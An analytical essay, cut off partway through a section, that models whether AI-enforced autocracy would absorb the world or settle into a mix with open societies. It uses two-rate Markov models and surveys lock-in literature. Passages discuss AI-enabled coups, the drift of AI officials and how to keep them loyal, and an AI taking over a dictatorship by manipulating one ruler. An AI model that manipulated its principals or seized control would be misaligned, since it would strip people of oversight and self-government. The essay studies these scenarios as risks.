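# Would AI-enforced autocracy absorb the world or settle into a stable mix with open societies?

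## The ratchet argument and the two-rate model of regime change

An AI-enforced autocracy is a regime without free political competition that relies on AI for surveillance, policing, administration or military force. An open society is a country whose people can remove their rulers through free political competition. Countries have crossed between autocracy and openness many times. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, classes every country before 1849 as an autocracy, because so few people could vote. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the share of autocracies in V-Dem's later data at about half. The recent drift is toward autocracy. José Kaire (2026) cites V-Dem's figure that 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian.

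Some writers on the long-term future think that advanced AI could make autocracies so hard to dislodge that they never fall. If open societies still occasionally became autocracies, eventually only autocracies would remain. This conclusion depends on whether such regimes would truly never fall or would keep some small yearly chance of ending.

### The argument and its disputed premise

A ratchet is a wheel that turns one way and cannot slip back. The ratchet argument about regimes has the same shape:

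1. Each year, every open society has some chance of becoming an AI-enforced autocracy, and that chance never drops below a fixed floor above zero.
2. An AI-enforced autocracy never becomes an open society.
3. No new open societies appear from elsewhere, for instance through secession.
4. Therefore every country ends up as an AI-enforced autocracy, and the world stays that way.

The logic is sound, because with no way back, even a tiny yearly risk is enough, given time. If the floor is 0.5% a year, an open society has a 99.5% chance of lasting through any given year, but its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.995^1000, which is under 1%. The argument also assumes that today's autocracies will get the technology. In *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Edson Reistad gives one reason to expect this fairly soon. He argues that the tools of lasting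 totalitarianism need weaker AI than human extinction through misaligned AI would.

The ratchet argument depends on the floor in the first premise. If the yearly risk to open societies started at 0.5% but halved every century, a little under half of them would never fall, even if no autocracy ever reopened. Most of the disagreement, though, is about the premise that the reopening rate (the yearly chance that an autocracy becomes an open society) is exactly zero.

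The philosopher William MacAskill argues for something close to that premise in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He says a ruling power could give an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most mental work) the goal of enforcing a constitution, which could then stay in force indefinitely. He first considers a single world hegemon, but adds that "individual countries could implement AGI-enabled lock-in within their own country". For a single country's lock-in to last, he says, the country must either become the hegemon or keep a stable share of world power. He does not claim, as the ratchet argument does, that all other countries will follow.

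MacAskill also means something weaker by "lock-in" than the ratchet needs. He takes his definition from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, for whom a feature of the world is locked in once most of the uncertainty about how it will turn out has gone. He prefers this to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course but never do. A regime with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending could easily count as locked in under this definition, but it would not satisfy the ratchet's second premise.

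Much of the writing on permanent dictatorship concerns a different route, in which one regime takes over most of the world. According to 80,000 Hours, a lasting totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government, and then remove every rival. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoting his own 2008 chapter on Econlib, gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. Neither source is describing the ratchet, in which countries fall one at a time, without conquest and for local reasons, and the number of autocracies only goes up. A reader could therefore think world conquest very unlikely and still find the ratchet persuasive.

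### Yearly rates and absorbing states

The ratchet argument is a claim about yearly rates of regime change. A backsliding rate of 0.5% means that an open society has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming an autocracy in any given year. The average wait is 200 years, but waits vary widely, and about 39% of open societies would become autocracies within the first century at that rate.

Estimates for long periods are easier to compare as annual rates. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with the researcher Tom Davidson, gives about a 10% likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. If the risk were the same every year, this would be equivalent to 0.35% a year, which sounds much less alarming but is the same estimate. At that annual rate, the chance of no coup in 30 years is 90%.

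Rates can also be converted into lifetimes. *Until the stars burn out*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for states of affairs that a powerful AI tries to preserve. If such a state has an average chance k of ending in any year, it lasts on average for (1/k) − 1 full years, so a k of one in a million gives 999,999 years. The post challenges the ratchet argument's assumption that the exit rate is zero. Its author argues that even a technologically mature superintelligence would face some risk it could not predict, and that this risk adds up over very long periods, but concedes that k might be so small that the universe stops being habitable first.

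A Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state, is the natural tool for modeling a whole world of countries. *Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, borrows an example from R. A. Howard in which a frog jumps among lily pads, and its current pad determines its chances of landing on each of the others. Here the pads are "open" and "autocratic", and each country is a frog that usually stays where it is. An absorbing state is a pad that a frog can reach but never leave. The ratchet's second premise amounts to the claim that "autocratic" is an absorbing state, which is false if the reopening rate is even slightly above zero.

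### The long-run share and how fast it arrives

Call the backsliding rate b and the reopening rate r, and let x be the fraction of countries that are autocratic. Each year a fraction b of the open countries turns autocratic, which adds b(1 − x) to the autocratic share. A fraction r of the autocracies opens up, which subtracts rx. The share stops moving when the two flows are equal:

b(1 − x) = rx, which gives x = b/(b + r).

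This is the stationary share, the long-run average fraction of countries that are autocratic. It does not depend on where the world started.

The two rates also determine how long the starting point matters. Next year's share is x + b(1 − x) − rx. Subtracting the stationary share from this gives a gap that is (1 − b − r) times the previous year's, so the gap shrinks by the same proportion, b + r, every year. About 37% of the original gap is left after 1/(b + r) years, the settling time, and about 5% after three settling times.

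The table shows the results for a world that starts half autocratic, with b at 0.5% a year. The rates are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

| Reopening rate | Autocratic share after 100 years | After 500 years | In the long run | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 65% | 82% | 83% | 167 years |
| 0.01% a year | 69% | 94% | 98% | 196 years |
| Zero | 70% | 96% | 100% | 200 years |

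The three worlds are hard to tell apart for the first century. Nearly all the changes in that period come from open societies falling, which they do at the same rate in every row, so someone counting regimes could hardly tell whether the reopening rate was 0.01% or zero. The rows separate later, when few open societies are left to fall and many autocracies might reopen.

Only the ratio of the two rates affects the long-run share. Doubling both leaves the share unchanged, but the world reaches it in about half the time. A small r is therefore not alarming in itself. A reopening rate of 0.01% produces a 98% autocratic world when b is 0.5%, but a half-autocratic one when b is also 0.01%. If r is zero, any b above zero eventually brings the share to 100%, and b affects only how long that takes. If 100 open societies faced a 0.5% rate with no way back, the last of them would fall, on average,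 after a little over a thousand years.

Discussions of the ratchet tend to overlook that the algebra is symmetrical. If b were zero and r were not, the world would end up entirely open. Forethought's essay mentions such a case, in which the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI-enforced institutions then preserve its founders' liberal ideas into the far future. Technology that protects a constitution from overthrow could in principle protect a free one. Someone who argues that AI drives r to zero must therefore also explain why it leaves b above zero.

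### A stable share of unstable countries

Individual countries can keep changing regime even when the share of autocracies is fixed. Economists use the same Markov chain to model employment. The lecture notes *Markov Chains and Unemployment* give each worker one probability of losing a job and another of finding one. When as many workers lose jobs as find them, the unemployment rate holds steady, even though the people out of work change from month to month.

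With 200 countries, b at 0.5% and r at 0.1%, about 167 countries (83%) are autocratic in the long run and 33 are open. About once every six years an autocracy opens up, and an open society becomes autocratic equally often. Each country's open spells average 200 years and its autocratic spells average 1,000, so on average it is autocratic for 1,000 of every 1,200 years, which is the same 83%.

If r is lowered to 0.01%, about four societies are open at any time. An autocracy reopens somewhere in the world about twice a century, and the average autocratic spell lasts 10,000 years. This is still a mix, so the ratchet argument's conclusion is still false here, but for people inside a given autocracy it differs little from permanent autocracy. Chance alone would also make every country autocratic at once about 2% of the time. This would not be an absorbing state, because one of them would eventually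 reopen.

### Collapse is not reopening

The model does not separately represent one autocracy replacing another, which happens often. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for only four years before a Vietnamese invasion drove them out, and another one-party state took over. After 1945, Nazi Germany gave way to an open society in the west and a second dictatorship in the east.

The collapse rate, c, is the yearly chance that an autocratic regime falls, whatever replaces it. The reopening rate, r, is c multiplied by the chance that an open society follows. If autocracies fall once a century on average (c = 1%) and one fall in ten leads to an open society, r is 0.1%. If they fall once in a thousand years on average and an open society always follows, r is also 0.1%. The long-run share is 83% in both cases, but the first has ten times as many revolutions, coups and defeats.

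The ratchet's second premise can therefore be true in two ways. Autocracies might never fall, or they might fall regularly but always be replaced by new autocracies, perhaps because whoever seizes the capital also seizes the surveillance system. Evidence that AI-enforced regimes can be toppled counts only against the first possibility. Critics of the ratchet also have to show that some collapses lead to open societies.

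The k in *Until the stars burn out* is closest to a collapse rate, since it covers any end to the preserved state, including an AI's own decision to pursue something else. The paper's guess for k is between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion a year, with the lower figure described as a wild guess. That estimate is for an AI spreading through space, not for a government. Even at the top of that range, and even if every collapse produced an open society, a b of 0.5% would leave 99.8% of countries autocratic in the long run. A critic can refute the ratchet argument as stated by showing that the chance of leaving autocracy is not zero, but that is the easy part, because the world could still end up almost as autocratic as the argument predicts.

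### The assumptions in dispute

Everyone in this debate can accept the algebra of the two-rate model, but they disagree about whether the model fits the world. The model is simple because it rests on four strong assumptions.

One assumption is that the rates are constant. This would make an autocracy in its 500th year as fragile as one in its first, which almost nobody on either side believes. MacAskill argues against constant rates with an idea he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for 10 years may use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. Such a regime's collapse rate keeps falling as it ages, so no single c describes it. *Until the stars burn out* also predicts that k will change, starting relatively high while the AI is weak and has competitors, dropping as it consolidates, and perhaps rising again when it meets other civilizations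 or its size makes coordination harder.

The model also assigns the same b to every open society and the same r to every autocracy. Political scientist Ian Bremmer gives a reason to doubt this in Nepali Times' *Can democracy survive AI?*. According to his "J-curve," which relates a country's openness to its stability, mature democracies are stable because they are open, consolidated autocracies are stable because they are closed, and the countries in between are the most likely to crack under stress. An average rate for all autocracies would mix consolidated regimes with shaky ones, and most of the collapses would come from the shaky ones.

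Another assumption is independence, meaning that what happens in one country does not change the odds in others. Conquest violates this assumption, as does any shock that hits many regimes at once. Bremmer's example is the spread of the internet and cheap communications, which he thinks once tipped the balance toward citizens in many countries at the same time, and he stresses that technology can shift the whole curve. MacAskill raises the possibility that defending territory could become, and remain, much easier than attacking it. Regimes would then stop changing through conquest, which would make independence more realistic, at least for war. This would protect the surviving open societies from their neighbours, but it would also remove one of the ways in which autocracies have fallen.

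Finally, the model has only two regime types. The 41% in Kaire's figure live in countries that are growing more authoritarian, some of them still open and others already autocracies, but the model records a change only when a country crosses from one type to the other. It also groups ordinary military dictatorships with states whose police and army run on AI, although the ratchet's second premise concerns only the AI-run states. If ordinary autocracies reopen fairly often and AI-enforced ones never do, the long-run result depends on the rate at which ordinary autocracies become AI-enforced, which the model leaves out.

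## The case that AI-enforced autocracy would absorb the world

The case for permanent autocracy starts from the reasons earlier regimes ended. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan concludes that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived mostly by accident rather than by nature. If so, later rulers could learn to avoid the accidents.

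### Succession and the view from abroad

By "totalitarian" Caplan means governments that try to remake how people think and behave, as distinct from ordinary authoritarian governments, which he considers already durable. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime, and Caplan sees every reason to think that a less aggressive Hitler would have stayed dictator for life. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, but their successors loosened control. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China toward a market economy, and Gorbachev's moderate liberalization grew until the Soviet Union broke up. Caplan thinks the Politburo could have prevented the breakup by considering only hard-liners for the top job. He admits that the sample is tiny, since the Soviet bloc's regimes were so intertwined that their fall amounts to about one observation.

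Caplan argues that the successors changed their minds mainly because party elites saw more of the outside world than their subjects did, and could see that people there were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. Caplan writes that "succession is the key to longevity", yet the contact that lets a regime keep up with its rivals also gives its future leaders reason to doubt the system. In his view, a world without free countries would remove this dilemma, because elites under a totalitarian world government, or in a handful of equally poor totalitarian states, would have no better society to compare with their own.

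Caplan thought better surveillance would not help an autocracy much, because the Soviet government after Stalin kept a whole nation in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to it came from closet sceptics inside the party. He worried about technologies that might expose such people or delay succession, such as brain scans, genetic screening and life extension for the leader, and mentioned AI only in a footnote.

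### Institutions staffed by AI

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. Such an institution would have to preserve its goal, stay faithful to it and fend off outsiders.

Preserving the goal is the easiest part. Rulers who wanted their aims to outlive them have had to write them down, and written instructions don't cover every new situation. A stored mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had studied the founders' wishes, could answer questions about new cases. Digital files also need not decay. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of an error at a particular spot, the majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of seven about 0.00003% of the time. This works only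 if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no single earthquake or bomb could destroy them all.

Staying faithful is harder, because an AI that runs a country has to learn, and learning might change what it values. Error correction protects against damaged files but not against an undamaged mind that changes its opinion. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies:

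- The institution could often reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- It could start up a fresh copy of the original AI for important decisions, so that the judge had no time to drift.
- Copies that had seen less of the world could supervise those that had seen more.
- A very cautious institution could halt philosophy, or even technological progress, to avoid meeting any idea that might unsettle its values.

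They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of the other two parts of the argument, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. The claim also assumes that someone has learned to give an AI the intended goals. They expect this to be easier for an institution that already dominates the world, because it could use slow and expensive methods and would need AI only about as capable as a person.

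They say that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They put the chance that a trillion-year society is feasible at 20% or more. A more powerful alien civilization might end the institution, which would in any case eventually run out of usable resources. Natural disasters are a smaller threat. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom they cite, estimates that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, or about one in a million per year. An institution of machines with its own power supply could also survive much of what would kill people.

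All of this is about what could be built. *AGI and Lock-in* has much less on whether anyone would build it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case for the importance of this century, and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough, but its detailed argument about outside threats covers only an institution with no serious rivals.

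### How AI would block each way out

Autocracies usually fall because of coups, splits in the elite, popular revolts, failed successions, military defeat or economic failure. AI would be better at preventing some of these than others.

A coup succeeds when enough soldiers, police and officials change sides or stand aside. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this could no longer happen once AI systems aligned with the regime's goal did those jobs. A central argument of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is that leaders who can replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them do not need to win over human supporters. The paper is mainly about how leaders might seize power this way, but the same systems would also let a ruler keep power without human supporters. The main weakness is that anyone who hacked the systems might take control of the whole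 state at once. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant institution.

Splits in the elite are the danger Caplan took most seriously, and AI would reduce this danger more than a brain scanner could. Testers could run copies of an AI official through a thousand rehearsals of a crisis, which they couldn't do with a human minister, and perhaps read its internal computations as well. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that if Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness, and they expect purpose-built AI to be safer for the regime.

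A popular revolt would face both surveillance and force. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one loyal AI watches each person all the time. They estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost around $10 an hour in 2022, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched, which few governments could afford. But they report that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the yearly cost per person would fall to roughly $300 to $15,000 after ten years. They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone this closely, since it could concentrate on stopping people from acquiring powerful weapons. Strikes would also lose their power, because machines would do the essential work. Rulers would not need to watch citizens who were designed to support the regime, and MacAskill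 expects that rulers could eventually choose the preferences of the next generation, most of whom would probably be AIs.

AI seems to solve succession more completely than autocracy's other problems, though the benefit may be modest. An AI ruler need not die, and medical advances might keep a human ruler alive. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. Caplan could reply that the average does not describe the cases he cares about, such as Stalin and Mao, who had already dealt with their rivals and ruled until they died. Ending aging would therefore help a regime most if it had already blocked the other ways a ruler can lose power.

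Economic failure threatens autocracies less than one might expect. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks a bad economy endangers a regime indirectly, by demoralizing its elites and weakening its army. AI might help the regime by making the country richer. It might also let the rulers ignore the economy altogether, because AI officials would not be demoralized by seeing a richer neighbour.

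Of the ways an autocracy can end, military defeat is the one AI does least to prevent. A regime whose AI systems were perfectly loyal could still lose to a country with better ones. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming an institution with uncontested dominance. A country without dominance would have to rely on something like the defence-dominant world that MacAskill describes, where even weak states can hold their territory. MacAskill also expects invention to slow eventually as society approaches "technological maturity", the point at which it has discovered nearly everything it can. This would ease Caplan's dilemma, since a closed country that already had every useful technology would not need to borrow any from abroad. Until then, it would still have to compete with the rest of the world in developing technology.

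### Never falling, and lasting long enough

The case has a strict version, in which the collapse rate of an AI-enforced autocracy is exactly zero, and a practical version, in which the rate is low enough for the regime to last through whatever period matters.

Almost nobody defends the strict version of this claim, that the world could never leave autocracy. Finnveden and colleagues write of "high probability" and list things that could end even a dominant institution. A regime with a 90% chance of lasting a million years still has, on average, about a one in ten million chance of collapsing each year. The arguments about loyal AI officials also don't show that every regime that fell would be replaced by another autocracy.

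The practical version is much easier to defend, but its plausibility depends on the period considered. A regime with a 0.01% chance of collapsing each year has about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a hundred thousand. Someone who cares about the next ten generations could reasonably treat it as permanent, but someone who cares about the next million years could do so only if the collapse rate fell as the regime aged. Finnveden and colleagues think the rate could fall, by a process much like MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", so the technology for total stability would not have to exist at the outset.

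### Choices that a later collapse would not undo

The best argument for the practical version is that a regime might determine the distant future without lasting very long. It would only have to be in power when someone makes a choice that later governments cannot reverse.

MacAskill's main candidate is the settlement of space. He estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that claim them first could keep them indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would give star systems to whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. He thinks settlement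 could become possible surprisingly soon after AI starts to drive explosive technological progress.

A simple calculation shows how much this argument matters. Let s be the yearly chance that an autocracy makes an irreversible choice of this kind, and let r be its reopening rate. If both rates are constant and small, the probability that the autocracy makes the choice before it reopens is roughly s/(s + r). The rates in the table are again illustrations.

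| Average wait for the choice | Reopening rate | Chance that the choice comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.1% a year | 95% |
| 50 years | 1% a year | 67% |
| 1,000 years | 1% a year | 9% |

Even an autocracy that reopens after a century on average would make the choice before reopening in two cases out of three, if the wait for that choice averaged 50 years. Critics who show that such regimes eventually fall would still need to show that they fall soon enough, or that the choice can wait.

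The long-run share of autocracies also stops mattering here, because the outcome depends on the share on the day of the choice. In the earlier example of a world that starts half autocratic, the share after a century was 65% with a reopening rate of 0.1% and 70% with no reopening. If governments divided up space at that point, it would make little difference whether autocracies could ever reopen.

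But the same figures leave 30% to 35% of countries open on that day, so irreversible settlement would preserve a mix, contrary to the ratchet argument. For autocracy to take everything, every power able to settle space would have to be autocratic, or one autocracy would have to be strong enough to exclude the rest. Only a few countries might be able to settle space, so their regimes would matter far more than the number of autocracies worldwide.

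The choice may also not be final. In MacAskill's description, the craft would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home. If a democratic government replaced the regime, it could send new instructions, and whether the colonies obeyed would depend on how the old regime had designed them. Even if strong defences kept a colony in possession of its star system, its own regime could still change. Finnveden and colleagues think that colonies with stable values could stay true to their founders across vast distances, but then the argument again depends on a collapse rate near zero, this time in the colonies.

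MacAskill discusses other choices that might outlast the people who made them. Believers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith, and parents or governments might fix the values of the next generation. If a regime designed its citizens to prefer autocracy and then fell anyway, they might well choose another autocracy, so revolutions could continue while the reopening rate stayed near zero.

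### From one lasting regime to a world of them

Even if one AI-enforced autocracy could last forever, it would not follow that every country will become one. The writing on lock-in mostly skips the question of how autocracy would spread from one country to the rest, because it starts with a single ruler of the world. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, reports that Riedel once defined the term using the idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

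Caplan's estimate of the risk depends heavily on whether the world comes under a single government. He puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5%, rising to 25% if the number of countries falls to one in the next thousand years and dropping to 0.1% if the number does not fall. The 0.1% estimate doesn't apply to the ratchet argument, which doesn't require a world government.

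His reasoning is more useful here than his numbers, and it supports both sides. He argues that having many independent countries raises the risk that one will liberalize and make the others look bad, which counts against total absorption. But if foreign examples are what corrupt autocratic elites, autocracies should become more secure as open societies disappear, and the reopening rate would be lowest when few open societies remained. This is probably the best reason to think that a world close to total absorption would become fully autocratic, and it does not require perfect AI.

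Caplan and MacAskill disagree about whether AI would produce a single ruler. In his footnote on AI, Caplan argues that modern communications make it very unlikely that the first country to achieve a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to remake world politics. MacAskill thinks AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and that one country or alliance will probably become far more powerful than the rest. If Caplan is right, conquest is less likely, but every autocrat gets the technology. That spread supports the ratchet argument better than a race with one winner would, since the winner might be an open society.

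The ratchet also depends on open societies continuing to fall. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that "if there's some fixed probability of entering a stable state every year", society will eventually enter one. There are fairly strong reasons to expect the risk to open societies to last. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI-enabled coups could happen even in established democracies, because the people who would normally refuse to take part would no longer be needed. MacAskill observes that leaders in countries as different as India, Hungary and Turkey have recently entrenched or extended their power. He also thinks that AI would give rulers more reason to hold on to power, since those who expected to live indefinitely would lose much more by leaving office.

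However, a "stable state" need not be an autocracy. Finnveden and colleagues include democratic decision-making among the goals an AI institution could preserve, and they suggest that some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run. Under MacAskill's AGI-enforced constitution, for example, the keepers would reload the original AGI from time to time to check that the working copies had not drifted, much as if Americans could bring back Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

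If autocracies never reopen, and each open society has a yearly chance b of falling and a yearly chance d of becoming permanently secure, then the fraction of open societies that eventually fall is b/(b + d). Autocracy therefore absorbs the whole world only if d is zero. If half of all countries start as autocracies and b is 0.5%, then 92% end up autocratic when d is 0.1%, and 75% when d is 0.5%.

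The ratchet's defenders argue that AI might secure autocracies but not open societies. An autocracy can try to block every route to change, while an open society has to let voters replace the government, and they may elect someone who wants to end elections. An AI-enforced constitution could let voters change everything except elections, but they would first have to trust an AI with the power to overrule them.

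## The case that the world would settle into a lasting mix

The opposing argument uses the same two rates as the ratchet argument: the yearly chance that an open society becomes an autocracy, and the yearly chance that an autocracy becomes open. It assumes that, for every country, both chances always stay at or above some small fixed minimum above zero. If so, no regime is permanent, and every country spends part of the long run open and part of it autocratic.

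Similar reasoning appears in debates about how far into the future people's actions can matter. MacAskill's essay for Forethought begins with the objection that the effects of what people do now will "wash out" over long enough periods. People who hold this view often make an exception for extinction, which is an absorbing state in the strict sense. Defenders of the lasting mix deny that AI-enforced autocracy is another exception.

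### The positive-floor theorem

This follows from a standard theorem about Markov chains. If a chain has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and some route from each state to every other, then with probability 1 it returns to every state infinitely often. The fraction of time it spends in each state also approaches a fixed number above zero, whichever state it starts in. For a single country with constant rates, the fraction of time spent as an autocracy approaches b/(b + r), the stationary share.

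The rates can vary, as long as each stays above a fixed minimum greater than zero. If the reopening rate never drops below 0.1% a year, an autocracy has at most a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Every autocratic spell therefore ends eventually, and by the same reasoning so does every open spell. If the backsliding rate also never exceeds 0.5% a year, then on average at least 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 17%, of countries are open in the long run.

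The theorem also covers a world of countries that influence one another, as long as each country keeps its floor whatever the others do. All of them might then be autocratic at once from time to time, but never permanently.

None of this implies that the open share will be large or that a fallen society will reopen soon. Both depend on how high the floor is, and the theorem holds whether the floor is one in ten or one in ten trillion. The case for a meaningful mix therefore has to rest on the actual causes of collapse.

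### Rulers misled by their own systems

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI may worsen an old weakness of autocracy. They treat governments as feedback systems, which adopt policies and then try to find out whether the policies worked. Elections, a free press and a legal opposition tell democratic leaders about their mistakes. Autocrats suppress these sources and have to find substitutes, which their own officials corrupt. China had built a disease-reporting system after the SARS outbreak of 2003. But when a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials punished the doctor who first reported it and kept saying there were no new cases.

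Farrell and colleagues expect that a ruler who uses machine learning instead of elections to learn what people think will have his own prejudices confirmed. If the police train a system on arrest records to find likely dissidents, it will pick out the groups they already distrust. More arrests will follow, which will seem to prove the system right. Democracies make the same mistake, but their victims can protest with some chance of success. Automated censorship makes this worse by removing complaints that would have warned leaders about a failing policy.

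Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) give a statistical version of the argument in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. If a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can ignore the alarms, or chase them and make enemies of people who were harmless. If they raise the alarm threshold, they miss more of the real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian predict that this dilemma will persist even with better AI, because dissidents are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort the data.

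The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that the problem is permanent. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million instead of one in a hundred, the same scan would produce about one false alarm. A lasting limit on accuracy would have to come from people's ability to hide what they think. False alarms are also a burden partly because human analysts have to check them, and capable AI could do that work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggests that a powerful AI reading everyone's communications could list the people who disagree with the government, including those who never said so.

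The ruler's own errors are harder to remove. Amodei also expects AI to give strategic advice, like a "virtual Bismarck", but a ruler has to be willing to take it. If a dictator trains his AI officials to share his ideology, they may also share his blind spots.

Even so, a badly informed regime can survive. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against the government's COVID restrictions. The government dropped many of the restrictions within weeks, detained some of the protesters, and stayed in power. In Iran, AI-driven street cameras failed to make women obey the dress code, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The regime survived through extreme violence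 that may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

These cases are good evidence that surveillance does not prevent unrest. But both governments survived, so the cases do little to show that the rate at which such regimes collapse will stay above some minimum. The Iranian government also still depended on people willing to shoot, and a regime with autonomous weapons would not.

### Rivals, faulty machines and successors

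If a state runs on AI, anyone who gets control of the AI could seize power. Amodei fears that a handful of people could one day operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Such an army would help a dictator control his subjects, but it would also make it easier for a security chief to overthrow him, because the chief would no longer need to win over the generals.

Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer, which is to make the AI loyal to a written goal instead of to whoever holds the passwords. But a ruler who did this would lose the power to change that goal later. Most rulers would probably want to keep that power, and a rival could then try to seize it. So even with AI, rulers would probably still face the danger of a rival taking control. That danger is much weaker support for the claim that part of the world would be open, since a security chief who has just captured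 a drone army has little reason to hold elections. Rivalry could lead to openness if no faction could defeat the others and they agreed to share power, but this is harder to imagine when one group can control all the weapons.

The AI could also take control of the regime. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, interviewed in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to takeover by an algorithm. In a dictatorship, an AI might need to manipulate only one person, whereas an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies.

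Lock-in theorists reply that the regime could test its AI thoroughly and reset it often. Those precautions help only if the AI was loyal when the regime tested it, and a regime in a hurry to replace its police might not wait to make sure. The risk is therefore probably highest in the early years and falls as engineers learn what goes wrong, so it is weak support for a permanent floor. An AI that overthrew a dictator would also be more likely to rule in his place than to hold an election.

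Succession is the cause most likely to produce an open society, because a new leader can liberalize from above, as Gorbachev did, without a revolt. The AI ruler that lock-in theorists imagine would close off this route almost completely. A human ruler who did not age would only delay succession, since he could still die in an accident or be assassinated. He could choose his heir carefully, but heirs sometimes change their minds once in power. As long as humans rule, there is some chance that a reformer will take over. Whether that chance persists depends on whether dictators would rather leave their countries to a person or a machine, which nobody can yet predict.

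### War and pressure from abroad

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and defends its members while denying chips to its adversaries. In his earlier essay, he wanted democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Anthropic, in a 2026 paper on the United States and China, argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and can keep it. If they kept it, they could put pressure on autocracies that even complete internal loyalty would not remove.

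Open societies are far from certain to keep a military lead, though, and the lead raises the reopening rate only while they hold it. War can also destroy open societies. If the two sides were evenly matched, neither could remove the other. Amodei compares this outcome to the rival empires of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each of which represses its own population and cannot overthrow the others. He thinks such regimes would be very hard to remove from within, because their people would have no powerful AI of their own.

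Nuclear weapons may become less reliable protection against conquest. Amodei worries that powerful AI could find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. That would make wars of conquest more likely, but either autocracies or open societies could win them.

When separate dangers threaten a regime, their yearly chances of ending it roughly add up. If misjudgment, rivalry, faulty AI, succession and war each had a 0.1% chance per year of ending an autocracy, the collapse rate would be about 0.5% per year, and autocracies would last about 200 years on average. If AI eliminated four of these dangers, the rate would fall only to 0.1%, and the average lifetime would be 1,000 years. The case for lock-in therefore fails if even one cause of collapse remains.

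This helps the critics, but only in an argument about collapse. Suppose the remaining danger was rivalry among the AI's controllers, and one palace coup in ten eventually led to an open society. The reopening rate would then be only 0.01%, as in the earlier example of a 98% autocratic world.

### If AI also protects open societies

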